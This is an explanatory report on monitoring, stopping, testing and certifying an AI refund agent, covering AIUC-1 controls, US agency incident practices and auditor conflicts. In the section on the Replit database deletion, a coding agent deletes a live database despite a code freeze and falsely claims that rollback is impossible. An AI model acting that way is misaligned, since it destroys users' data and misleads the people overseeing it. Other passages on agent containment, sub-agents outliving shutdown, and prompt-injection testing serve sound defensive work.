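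None of the three faults came from a planned new version of the model, so a customer that tested its agent only after announced changes would have had no reason to test for them. The retailer can run the same 50 test conversations every night and compare the results with those of previous weeks. It should also sort complaints by date and topic, because in the Claude case users noticed the problem before the developer's monitoring detected it.

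### Who receives each alert

An alert needs a named recipient who can act on it. AIUC-1 mentions assigning alert owners only in the supplemental control of E009, but the practice makes sense for every alert. The retailer might divide its alerts as follows.

| Signal | Recipient | When |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved function or server, or the agent's credentials in use outside the gateway | Security engineer on call | Immediately, day or night |
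| 17 or more refunds in an hour | Engineer on call | Immediately, day or night |
| No records from the agent for 15 minutes | Engineer on call | Immediately, day or night |
| Refund in the payment system with no gateway record | Engineer on call and finance | As soon as the nightly comparison finds it |
| Unusual access by a contractor | Security team and the employee responsible for that contractor | Same day, or immediately if data has left the company |
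| Reviewing model flags a refund | Customer-service manager | Same working day |
| Mistake in a random sample | The agent's owner | Same day if serious, otherwise weekly |
| Worse behaviour after a change | The person who approved the change | Before more customers get the new version |

The first three alerts should wake someone up, because the earlier estimate of a $500 loss depends on a person stopping the agent within 15 minutes. An email to a shared mailbox won't wake anyone at 2 a.m. The engineer on call also needs permission to stop the agent without asking a manager first.

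For each fault, the retailer should also record how long it lasted and what revealed it. AIUC proposed that financial institutions classify incidents by how long they took to detect and the channel that revealed them. If customer complaints revealed most of the faults, the retailer's own monitoring is too slow or covers the wrong things.

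## Stopping an agent and dealing with a failure

An alert limits the damage only if someone can stop the agent. An engineer can pause a single conversation, shut down the whole system or do something in between, and each option leaves different things running.

### Five ways to stop an agent

| Action | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one conversation | The agent's next steps for that customer | All other conversations, and any refund already sent in this one |
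| Disable one tool at the gateway | New refunds in every conversation | Emails, including emails that promise a refund |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | New logins to the systems behind the tools, by any route | Replies in the chat, and access through tokens that haven't expired |
| Freeze the whole system | Conversations, tool calls and scheduled tasks | Refunds that the payment system has already accepted |
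| Revert to an earlier version | New mistakes caused by the latest change | The effects of everything the faulty version did |

If refunds look wrong, the retailer should disable the refund tool first. This stops new losses within seconds, and the agent can still tell customers where their parcels are. The retailer must also add to the agent's prompt that refunds are unavailable, or the agent may keep promising them.

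A full freeze makes sense when staff can't tell how far a fault extends, for example if the agent has emailed several customers other people's addresses. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that failing to grasp the scope of an incident can lead to excessive system-wide suspension. Good execution records help staff work out that scope, so they also help the retailer avoid stopping more than it needs to.

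Revoking an agent's credentials may not end its access immediately, because many systems accept an access token until it expires, without checking whether anyone has cancelled it. If the agent's tokens last an hour, it may keep its access for up to an hour after the revocation. The retailer can use tokens that expire within minutes, or block the agent's account in the payment system itself. Some teams make the mistake of stopping the program but leaving its tokens valid. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, recommends revoking the tokens too, then searching for anything the agent left behind, such as new app permissions or notes for other agents.

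Reverting works only if the retailer has saved the prompt, tool definitions and filter settings together as one version. It won't help if the provider has changed the model. If the agent has a memory, notes saved by the faulty version can also carry the mistake into the restored one.

### Actions already under way

When an engineer disables the refund tool, some refunds may already be queued for the payment system. Some stop buttons let queued requests finish so that no data is lost, but here that would pay out the refunds the engineer wants to prevent. Deleting the queued refunds would also be wrong, because some of the claims are genuine. The retailer should hold the queue until a person has checked it.

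Each refund should have its own reference number so that the payment system can reject duplicates. Otherwise, a second attempt after a failed connection could pay the customer twice.

An agent may also delegate work to a sub-agent, which can have its own credentials and carry on after the first agent stops. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can use many tools and connected services. The workshop report calls for more work on containing agents through their permissions. If the retailer adds a sub-agent, the gateway should tie the sub-agent's permissions to the first agent's and cancel both together.

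Stopping an agent doesn't recall the emails it has sent, and a refund is hard to get back once it reaches the customer's card. The retailer can make refunds easier to reverse by having the gateway hold each one for an hour before sending it. Few customers would notice, since card refunds usually take days to arrive. The joint guidance that the UK and four other countries issued in May 2026 supports this trade-off. It advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

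### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

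The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. The agent's access still let it delete live data, and no separate system checked its commands before they reached the database. A person watching for alerts could hardly have helped, because a deletion can finish in seconds. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, which would keep an agent's experiments away from live data.

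The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried Replit's rollback function and recovered the data. Staff should therefore check the backup system directly and not rely on the agent's account of what they can recover.

Restoring a database, unlike reverting a prompt, can erase valid data. If the retailer restored its order database to an hour-old backup, it would lose every genuine order placed since then. Restoring a backup is the right remedy for a mass deletion, but for a few wrong refunds it is better to correct each entry.

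### What AIUC-1 requires

C009, on real-time feedback and intervention, is optional. A company that selects it must let users pause, stop or redirect the system and report problems, and must make these functions accessible to people with disabilities. Reviewing the feedback regularly is supplemental. The retailer's users are mainly its customers, and a customer who has just received $60 they were not owed has little reason to stop the system.

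AIUC told the FSB that staff should be able to pause, constrain or revoke an agent, or move it to a safe state, and that someone should test whether this works. The closest match in AIUC-1 is "system freeze capabilities", an example in the controls for the three failure plans. None of those controls includes a drill, so a certified agent could have a freeze function that nobody has tested.

The failure plans themselves are compulsory. The table shows their core controls.

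| | E001: security breaches | E002: harmful outputs | E003: hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A privacy or security breach | Significant harm to customers | Substantial financial loss for customers |
| Owner | A breach response lead who can engage outside counsel | Staff with assigned mitigation tasks | Staff with assigned mitigation tasks |
| Notification | Procedures covering, for example, customers, regulators and vendors | Customers, with executive approval for significant incidents | Customers, with executive approval for significant incidents |
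| Remedy | For example, a freeze, security fixes and changes to access | For example, a freeze, suppressed outputs and system adjustments | For example, a freeze, model adjustments and closer monitoring |
| Evidence | Logs and user activity, with guidance on preserving them for legal review | None specified | None specified |

Of the three failure plans, only E001 covers evidence. The agent's logs should already exist under E015, but someone has to suspend their routine deletion after an incident, so the retailer should copy the part of E001 on evidence into the other two plans.

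A larger gap is that none of the plans clearly covers a wrong action. When the agent refunds $60 for a kettle that was only late, nobody has breached its security, and the customer has gained money. The retailer needs a fourth plan for wrong tool calls. One page is enough to name who may stop the agent without asking permission, who contacts customers, which records to keep and who approves the restart.

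### A failure by the clock

Suppose the retailer changes the prompt at 09:00, telling the agent to resolve complaints quickly. The agent starts treating late parcels as damaged. It still issues eight genuine refunds an hour, but it now also issues a wrong $60 refund every five minutes. The total of 20 refunds an hour is within the gateway's limit.

| Time | Event | Wrong refunds so far |
|---|---|---|
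| 09:05 | The agent issues the first wrong refund | 1 |
| 09:45 | The 17th refund within an hour triggers the alert | 9 |
| 09:49 | The engineer on call opens the alert | 9 |
| 09:57 | The engineer decides to stop refunds | 11 |
| 09:58 | The gateway blocks the refund tool | 11 |
| 10:02 | The engineer revokes the payment credential and confirms that a test refund fails | 11 |
| 10:40 | Staff finish checking every refund since 09:00 | 11 |
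| 12:15 | The agent's owner approves a restart | 11 |

The engineer spends eight minutes reading four recent traces. In three of them the customer complained only about lateness, and all three show the new prompt's version number. That is enough evidence to disable the tool, because an unnecessary pause would only delay some refunds. Revoking the credential a few minutes later protects against any calls that bypass the gateway.

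To reconcile the refunds, staff start from the payment system's list, which would also include any that bypassed the gateway. It shows 18 refunds since 09:00, which take 36 minutes to check at two minutes each. Seven are genuine, and the 11 wrong ones total $660. If the payment system can still cancel two of those, the loss falls to $540. The retailer should probably write this off, since the customers did nothing wrong and chasing them would take staff time. A bank whose agent had sent $50,000 to the wrong account would have to try to recover the money.

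**Restart.** The engineer restores the old prompt and replays all 18 conversations in a test environment. The agent should no longer give refunds for the 11 late parcels but should still refund the seven genuine claims. The test includes the genuine claims because an agent that refused everyone would pass a test on the late parcels alone. The agent's owner then approves the restart, the engineer issues a new credential, and the agent handles refunds for a tenth of conversations at first. In the meantime, about 18 customers with genuine claims have had to wait for a person.

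Wrong refunds went out for 53 minutes, including 40 minutes before the alert. The earlier $500 ceiling was based on someone stopping the agent within 15 minutes of the fault starting, which is impossible if the alert takes 40. An engineer working twice as fast would have prevented only one wrong refund. Holding refunds for an hour would have prevented all 11, because the first would not have gone out until 10:05.

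The gateway could also disable the refund tool automatically when the alert goes off. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from the NIST workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. An automatic stop would have prevented two refunds totalling $120, but this alert goes off by chance about once every eight days, and each false alarm would interrupt refunds for honest customers. The retailer can reasonably leave the decision to a person, but for an agent that can delete a database, an automatic stop is worth the interruptions.

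### Measuring the response in a drill

AIUC suggests that financial institutions track how long they take to detect, contain, reverse and reconcile wrong actions. A drill lets the retailer measure these times before a real failure. The organiser connects a copy of the agent to the payment system's test mode, gives it a faulty prompt and doesn't tell the engineer on call when the drill will start.

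| Interval | Starts | Ends | Minutes in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First wrong refund | Alert | 40 |
| Response | Alert | Engineer opens it | 4 |
| Decision | Engineer opens the alert | Engineer posts the decision in the incident chat | 8 |
| Containment | Decision | Test refund fails | 5 |
| Reconciliation | Test refund fails | Staff have checked every refund | 38 |
| Restart | Staff have checked every refund | Owner approves | 95 |

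The times should come from system records, because people remember them badly under pressure. Containment ends when a refund fails, not when the engineer clicks "revoke", so the drill will expose a token that still works.

The organiser also knows how many wrong refunds the copy made. If it made 11 and staff find nine, the retailer learns that its reconciliation misses some errors, which it might never discover in a real incident. At least one drill should take place at night, when the response is likely to be slowest.

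A discussion exercise costs less than a live drill. In-Q-Tel (2026), a US investment organisation that works with intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. A role-play can reveal that two managers each expect the other to approve the restart, but the retailer needs a live drill to measure how long a revoked token keeps working. It should do the role-play first and then the drill.

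### The US agencies' ten practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents. The document's title uses "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order requires US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

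The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents", according to wording quoted by TechRadar. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as emphasising undeployed systems with reduced safeguards. A retailer with a refund agent is therefore not the main audience, but it can use much of the advice.

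National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Minimal access, a strict list of permitted network connections, fast ways to end an agent's activity, drills, and a risk assessment before work begins |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Monitoring of the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network; decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary; tests of the monitors |
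| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserving evidence, including rejected tool calls; automatic shutdown of the affected run; pausing similar agents; revoking credentials |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuilding from verified copies, checking that the safeguards work, and replaying the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8 to 10 | Telling affected parties, meeting legal duties to notify government, voluntarily reporting near misses, and informing the public where appropriate |

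Some of this advice doesn't apply to the retailer. For example, it can't preserve the model's weights (its trained parameters) if it rents the model. The agencies also recommend a shutdown policy for monitor outages as well as for misbehaviour, so the retailer should disable refunds if the gateway stops producing records. It can also follow their advice to check key facts with people and with models from outside the model family involved in the incident.

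The agencies define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent that compromise its operator's policies or controls. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. Actions that result from prompt injection fall outside the definition because they count as instructed by the attacker. This distinction helps a developer study whether its model departs from instructions by itself, but it is little help to the retailer in the first hour, because the money leaves the same way in both cases and the same block stops it.

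TechRadar also notes that the agencies tell an organisation to revoke the credentials it controls. If an outside vendor ran the retailer's agent, the retailer would have to cancel any access it had granted in its own systems. It also couldn't rely on the vendor to notify it promptly. In 2026 incidents, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one that affected three companies, so even 90 days of access logs may be too few.

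National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. Given their intended audience, that is more plausible for AI developers than for ordinary businesses. The May guidance fits a retailer better. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* counts more than 100 recommendations in it for organisations that build, deploy and operate agents. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that a possible second part would cover malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. That would include a refund agent misreading complaints.

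## Testing the safeguards and proving them to an auditor

AIUC-1 calls for tests of the safeguards that should prevent faults in an agent. The company runs some of these tests, outsiders run the others, and an auditor checks the evidence. The standard doesn't call for drills, which measure how quickly staff can stop a faulty agent.

### From internal tests to a certificate

Under C002, the retailer tests its agent before release and again before any change that needs formal approval. The core controls cover written results, an assessment of the problems found, and sign-off from a designated person. Building the tests into the normal software release process is a supplemental control.

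Six further requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. B001 covers attacks such as prompt injection, C010 harmful outputs, C011 out-of-scope outputs, D002 hallucinations and D004 tool calls. C012 covers high-risk outputs from the company's own risk taxonomy, so the retailer could have testers try to obtain a stranger's address. Most of the core controls concern the testers' qualifications and independence, the scope of the tests, and the records of results and repairs, and none sets a pass mark.

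According to Sigman, the certification process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies, documents and safeguards, and helps to close them. It then runs its technical tests on the system in production, and the auditor examines the evidence afterwards. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* says instead that the auditor collects the evidence and identifies the gaps. According to Sensiba, the company repairs the faults the tests reveal, Sensiba sends its final report to AIUC, and AIUC issues the certificate.

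The certificate is valid for 12 months, as long as the agent keeps passing the quarterly tests. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from a company that sells AI security tests, notes that AIUC has published no procedure for an agent that fails one. It is therefore unclear how long a vendor could keep displaying its certificate while it repairs the fault.

Eight weeks is also too short to show that a control works over time. Several core controls call for quarterly work, such as reviews of access rights and attack detection. A company that introduced these reviews when the process began will have done each at most once. A SOC 2 Type 2 report, by comparison, covers how a company's controls operated over a longer period, usually several months. A renewed AIUC-1 certificate should be stronger evidence than a first one, because the vendor will have a year of logs and quarterly results.

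### One refund risk, from the control to the decision

In its submission to the FSB, AIUC uses an unauthorised refund to show how the evidence for one risk should fit together. The table applies that example to the retailer, with invented test results.

| Step | The retailer's evidence |
|---|---|
| Risk | The agent pays a refund it has no authority to pay, or uses the wrong payment tool |
| Control objective | The agent uses only approved tools, within its limits |
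| Configuration (D003.1 and D003.2) | The live gateway policy: three permitted functions, $100 a refund, 20 refunds an hour, and never more than the customer paid for the order |
| Log (D003.3) | Records of all tool calls, including a $150 refund that the gateway stopped |
| Outside test (D004.1) | 300 attempts to obtain unauthorised refunds, other customers' data, or decisions outside the agent's scope, plus 60 genuine claims |
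| Acceptance criterion | No unauthorised payment or disclosure, and at least 57 genuine claims paid |
| Finding | Two refunds that took the total above what the customer had paid; 59 genuine claims paid |
| Repair and retest | A corrected gateway rule, and no failures in the second round |
| Decision | The agent's owner approves refunds up to $100, on condition that finance compares the gateway's records with the payment system's every night |

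In both failed cases, an employee had already refunded part of the order by phone. The gateway counted only the agent's own refunds, so a customer who had paid $60 and received $20 from the employee got another $60 from the agent. The $100 cap worked, but the rule about the order's total did not.

The agent resisted 298 of the 300 attempts, or 99.3%, but failed the criterion. The retailer must set the criterion before the test, because afterwards it would be tempting to accept two failures in 300. The engineer changes the gateway so that it checks the payment system for the total already refunded. The tester then repeats the two failed cases, adds 50 new orders with earlier refunds, and reruns the original tests in case the repair has broken something else.

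Some risk remains after the retest. A customer who falsely claims that a kettle arrived broken may still get $60, because the agent is authorised to make that payment. The owner has to accept this risk explicitly, and the report should record that decision and the level of wrong refunds that would reopen it.

An auditor should reject evidence that leaves a gap between these steps:

- a written policy with a $100 limit, when the live gateway allows $1,000
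- a screenshot of the right setting that comes from a test environment, or from before the latest change
- a log that contains only successful refunds, so that nobody can tell whether the gateway has ever stopped one
- a log with no trace of calls that the outside tester made
- a test report on an earlier model
- a fault marked as fixed, with no retest

AIUC told the FSB that evidence from real deployments should cover both a control's design and its operation. The gateway's configuration shows the design, and the log shows whether the control worked. If the agent has never attempted a refund above its limit, the log can't show whether the limit works. In that case, the retailer can attempt a refund of $101 in a test environment with the same configuration while the auditor watches.

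A few such attempts are enough to test a fixed limit, because the code compares two numbers and gives the same result every time. Testing a model's behaviour takes far more attempts because its answers vary.

### What 900 or 2,000 tests can show

Certified companies often announce how many tests their agents went through. The table covers the automation company UiPath, the accounting firm KPMG and the audit software company Fieldguide (2026).

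| Company | Certified product | Tests announced | Pass rate announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath | A suite that includes Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot | More than 2,000 | No |
| KPMG | aIQ Capture | More than 900 | No |
| Fieldguide | Field Agents | "Thousands" | No |

Without a pass rate, the number of tests shows only how much testing was done. A company could publish the same announcement whether its agent passed all 900 tests or failed 90 before repairs. Many announcements also claim a first. UiPath calls itself the first certified enterprise automation platform, and in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), BlackLine calls itself the first certified "agentic financial operations platform". These claims reflect when a company was certified and how narrowly it defined its category. A buyer can ask the vendor for the detailed results, which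 Sensiba lists among the documents a client receives.

Suppose that an agent passed every test. If the tests were independent and drawn at random from the agent's real work, statistics would give an upper limit on its true failure rate, with 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of tests)

The limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, which gives about 0.33% for 900 tests and 0.15% for 2,000. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.33% would have a 5% chance of passing all 900 tests. With 10,000 conversations a day, the retailer could still have up to about 33 failures a day at the 0.33% limit, or 15 at the 0.15% limit.

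Even those limits don't apply to certification tests, because the testers choose the scenarios. Schellman describes the scenarios as adversarial and derived from real incidents, whereas most of the retailer's customers want to know where their parcel is. The agent could fail less often with customers than in the tests, because few customers attack it, or more often, because attacks may not reveal ordinary misunderstandings such as the refund for a late kettle.

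Many of the tests are also variants of the same kind of attack, according to Mindgard, which puts AIUC's library at more than 5,000 scenarios. If 900 tests consisted of 30 attacks in 30 wordings each, and the agent handled every wording of an attack the same way, they would count as only 30 independent trials. The upper limit would then be 9.5% instead of 0.33%. With real variants, the limit falls somewhere between the two.

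A large total can also include few tests of a particular product or risk. If UiPath's 2,000 tests were split evenly between the three products it names, each would have had about 667, for a limit of 0.45%. KPMG's tests covered hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety, prompt injection and other scenarios. An even split between those five groups would leave 180 tests in each, for a limit of about 1.7%. The same library may also suit some agents better than others. KPMG's list of certified companies includes Fin, which makes a customer-service agent, and Cursor, which makes a coding agent, and the tools that could be misused are very different for each agent.

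The number of times the testers ran each scenario is also unknown, because none of the three announcements gives it. A model can give different answers to the same message, so a single run can miss a failure. If an agent fails a scenario one time in ten, the testers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Attackers can exploit the same randomness by repeating an attack. If each attempt had a 0.33% chance of success, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

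Certification tests are better suited to finding specific faults and comparing versions. If the agent failed 2 of 300 scenarios last quarter and fails 12 of the same 300 now, it has probably gotten worse, though neither figure is its failure rate with customers. To estimate that rate, the retailer has to review random samples of real conversations.

### Changes that call for new tests

A test result applies to the system the testers examined. AIUC gave the FSB a list of ten kinds of change that could undermine an earlier result. The examples and suggested tests below are for the retailer.

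| What changes | Example | What to test again first |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its version, provider, fine-tuning or safety settings | The provider retires the current model | Everything that depends on the model's judgement |
| Prompts, policies, retrieval sources or guardrails | A new instruction to resolve complaints quickly | Refund decisions and factual accuracy |
| Data, its sensitivity or the rights to use it | Access to customers' dates of birth | Leaks of personal data |
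| Tools and connected systems | A function for issuing gift cards | Tool calls |
| Identities, permissions, transaction limits or approval thresholds | A refund cap of $500 instead of $100 | The gateway's limits and the maximum loss |
| Memory, autonomy or delegation | Notes kept from earlier conversations | Leaks between customers |
| Monitoring, logging, recovery or human oversight | No staff to approve refunds at night | Alerts and the stop procedure |
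| Hosting, suppliers or the deployment environment | A new payment provider | Credentials and connections |
| Scale, location, customers or purpose | A launch in France | Filters and answers in French |
| Threats, incidents, declining performance or new capabilities | An attack on a similar agent | Resistance to that kind of attack |

The core control under E004 has a shorter list: model selection, important changes to the main prompt, added or removed guardrails, changes to the user's workflow, and other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% shift in test performance. It doesn't mention transaction limits. Raising the refund cap to $500 would increase the maximum overnight loss from $24,000 to $120,000, but might not change any of the model's test scores. The retailer should therefore use the longer list to decide which changes need approval.

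The company doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment if the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. If a change takes the agent outside its operating envelope, the company should also reconsider the deployment itself before expanding the agent's use. Adding gift cards would be such a change for the retailer, since its envelope excludes them.

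Replacing the model affects more than most other changes, even if the new model comes from the same developer. Suppose the retailer tries two models on 300 test complaints about late parcels. The current model wrongly reports damage in 3 of them, and a cheaper one in 30. If the retailer switched to the cheaper model, it would probably pay far more wrong refunds, even with the same prompt, tools and limits.

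The gateway would stop a $150 refund whichever model proposed it. But it relies on the model to give the right reason for each refund, so it would let through a $60 refund for damage the customer never mentioned. The retailer can confirm the fixed limits in an hour, but it needs to rerun every test that depends on the model's judgement.

Outside tests are quarterly, so if a vendor replaces its model the day after one, customers could use the new version for three months before an outside tester examines it. Until then, they depend on the vendor's internal tests under C002.

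### Objections to AIUC's combined roles

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, is the most detailed criticism. Zeltser's first objection is that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which agent, tools, data flows and deployment context to certify. AIUC proposed definitions of an agent and an agentic system to the FSB, but the July requirements contain neither. Even with a definition, a vendor with ten agents could certify the safest one and advertise the certificate on its home page. Sigman reports that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, which is good practice, but AIUC-1 doesn't require it.

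Zeltser also objects that the vendor chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Speed is also part of AIUC-1's appeal. When Schellman became the first auditor, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said the partnership would make the process "faster and more efficient". An auditor who took six months over the same evidence would probably lose clients, though the emphasis on speed doesn't show that the audits are lax.

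The objection Zeltser considers most important is that AIUC writes the standard, tests against it, issues the certificates and sells insurance. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that these combined roles create a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the situation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC has a similar incentive to be lenient, because a stricter test means fewer certificates and fewer potential insurance customers.

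Sigman's description of the process implies another conflict, because AIUC helps companies close the gaps in their safeguards and then tests those safeguards. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, prohibits those bodies from consulting on such systems so that they don't assess their own advice. AIUC's final say over certificates is less unusual. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses for bodies that certify AI management systems, makes each body responsible for its own certification decisions. But those certifiers, unlike AIUC, answer to an outside accreditation body.

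Certified companies have other ties to the standard. UiPath is a founding technical contributor. When KPMG announced its certificate, it also announced that it was joining the AIUC-1 consortium. Auditors can use Fieldguide's certified platform for AIUC-1 audits. Buyers should know about these ties, although companies often help write the standards they follow, and their expertise can improve the result.

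AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast episode with Dattani and Schellman's Danny Manimbo, likewise presents insurance through Lloyd's of London as changing the incentives. The argument has some force, since an ordinary certification body has no direct financial stake in a client's later failures.

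The strength of this incentive depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, which cites media reports, AIUC designs, prices and sells policies but is not a licensed insurer. Its partners, which reportedly include Beazley, pay the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how low the losses are.

Suppose AIUC sold policies worth $10 million in premiums, for a fixed commission of 15% and a bonus of 5% if claims stayed low. In a year with $20 million in claims, AIUC would lose the $500,000 bonus but keep $1.5 million. These figures are invented, and AIUC's actual terms may be stricter. A partner that lost money could also end the arrangement, which would hurt AIUC more than losing the bonus. Even so, insurance gives AIUC little reason to worry about certified agents whose owners never buy a policy.

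AIUC told the FSB that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance and had therefore kept its recommendations neutral between vendors. It also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC's own tests, because a weakness that its scenario library doesn't cover could go unnoticed in every certified agent.

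AIUC is less careful in its marketing. In Fieldguide's announcement, Dattani says that auditors "can now confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Buyers should rely instead on what AIUC told the FSB two months later, that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

### What the AICPA and new auditors change

The AICPA partnership of October 2026 is the strongest answer to the objection about auditors. *A new frontier*, an article in the AICPA's own magazine, Journal of Accountancy, argues that certified public accountants (CPAs) are well placed to assess AI systems because a strict licensing regime oversees their independence and objectivity. An accountant who approved poor evidence might therefore have to answer to a licensing board as well as to AIUC. The improvement is limited, though, because Schellman and Sensiba were already CPA firms, and the vendor still chooses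 and pays the auditor.

Combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2 could help buyers check the scope of the audit. A SOC 2 report describes the system, so a buyer can compare that description with the product on offer. The vendor still decides which system to submit.

The partnership does little about AIUC's combined roles. When Sensiba announced its full accreditation on 4 November, 16 days after news of the partnership, it still described AIUC as both the accrediting body and the company that runs the technical tests. The AICPA also has a joint product with AIUC, so it is a partner with an interest in the product's success rather than a supervisor.

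With Sensiba's accreditation, vendors no longer depend on one audit firm, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows that the UK's national standards body offers the service too. Competition among auditors should lower prices, but it also makes it easier for a vendor to look for a lenient one. AIUC's observation of Sensiba's first audit helps guard against this, especially if AIUC keeps observing auditors after full accreditation.

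AIUC would need to make changes to answer Zeltser and Korman convincingly. An outside body could accredit it, or a separate company could run the tests. An easier first step would be to publish how many tests certified agents fail at the first attempt, by category, and how many vendors AIUC has turned down. If nearly every applicant passed, buyers would know that the certificate does little to distinguish one applicant from another.

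### What to check in a certificate

A buyer should ask for the audit report and the latest test results, because the certificate alone contains too little detail. These checks combine Zeltser's advice with the evidence that AIUC recommends to financial institutions:

1. Find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and compare them with the product you would use. Zeltser warns that a vague scope such as "the agent" usually means that the certificate won't cover it.
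2. Check which release of AIUC-1 the auditor used, and which optional requirements and supplemental controls the vendor selected. For an agent that handles money, the most important are human approval (D003.4), full execution records (E015.2) and monitoring by risk category (C008).
3. Ask for the date and results of the latest quarterly test as well as the annual audit, and for a list of everything that has changed since.
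4. Ask how many tests the agent failed in each category, how serious the failures were, how often the testers ran each scenario, and who set the acceptance criteria. The vendor should be able to show a retest for every repair.
5. Look closely at the safety and society requirements. Zeltser points out that documents alone can satisfy some of them. For the society requirements, check that the model developer's test results cover the model now in use.
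6. Read the open findings and the conditions of approval, and find out who is responsible for each.
7. Put a duty to notify you in the contract. It should apply before the vendor changes the model, tools or limits, and whenever the agent fails a quarterly test.
8. Test the agent in your own configuration before customers use it. A bank with a payment limit of $1,000 should attempt a payment of $1,001 and confirm that no money moves.

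## Safeguards without a governance programme

The retailer can build its gateway, filters, logs and stop procedure without writing an AI policy or holding a management review. It could have well-tested refund limits while nobody in the company knows how many other AI systems it runs.

*AI in financial services* (2026), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), collects examples of good and poor practice that the regulator saw in its supervision and its AI testing schemes. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had deployed AI tools before they had clear governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for escalating them or challenging decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. These examples don't show whether the same firms had good safeguards, or how common the problem is.

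### Why safeguards often come first

The most persuasive reason is inferred from how agents work. An engineer will notice before launch that an agent without a refund cap and an hourly limit could drain the payment account, whereas skipping a management review does no visible harm on the first day. This explains what a sensible company would do, but some companies are less careful. MSP Channel's *AI governance gaps pose risks in financial services* reports the consulting firm EY's finding that nearly a quarter of financial firms had inadequate measures to protect their AI systems from unauthorised access or corruption.

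Safeguards are also easier to buy than governance. Cloud and model providers offer filters, gateways and logs that a developer can switch on in an afternoon, but no supplier can decide who in the company may accept a risk. It is a reasonable guess that the availability of these products leads companies to postpone governance.

There is some evidence that security audits make it easier to adopt safeguards for agents. Fieldguide already had a SOC 2 Type 2 report when it obtained its AIUC-1 certificate. A company that has been through such an audit usually has access controls and logs that it can extend to an agent. But Fieldguide also had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by then, so it isn't an example of safeguards without governance. Customers may also press vendors for governance as well as safeguards. Sigman, whose employer Schellman sells audits, writes that large buyers increasingly include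 AI governance requirements when they evaluate vendors.

The last reason, inferred from what ISO/IEC 42001 requires, is a shortage of staff. For example, the standard requires internal audits to be objective and impartial. In a firm of 12 people, the engineer who built the agent can't credibly audit it, and perhaps nobody else understands it. The firm can pay an outsider to do the audit, but the engineer can set a refund cap in an hour.

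### What surveys have measured

The best recent figures come from UK finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, had 196 respondents, 105 of which answered the full questionnaire. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that most respondents had formal AI governance arrangements. Controls on data risks before deployment were more common than ongoing monitoring and review. Governance therefore seems more widespread in this sector than at least one important safeguard.

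The sponsors are regulators with nothing to sell, but firms answering their own supervisor have a reason to describe their governance favourably. The survey also includes few agents like the retailer's. Although 80% of the full respondents had deployed agents, only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

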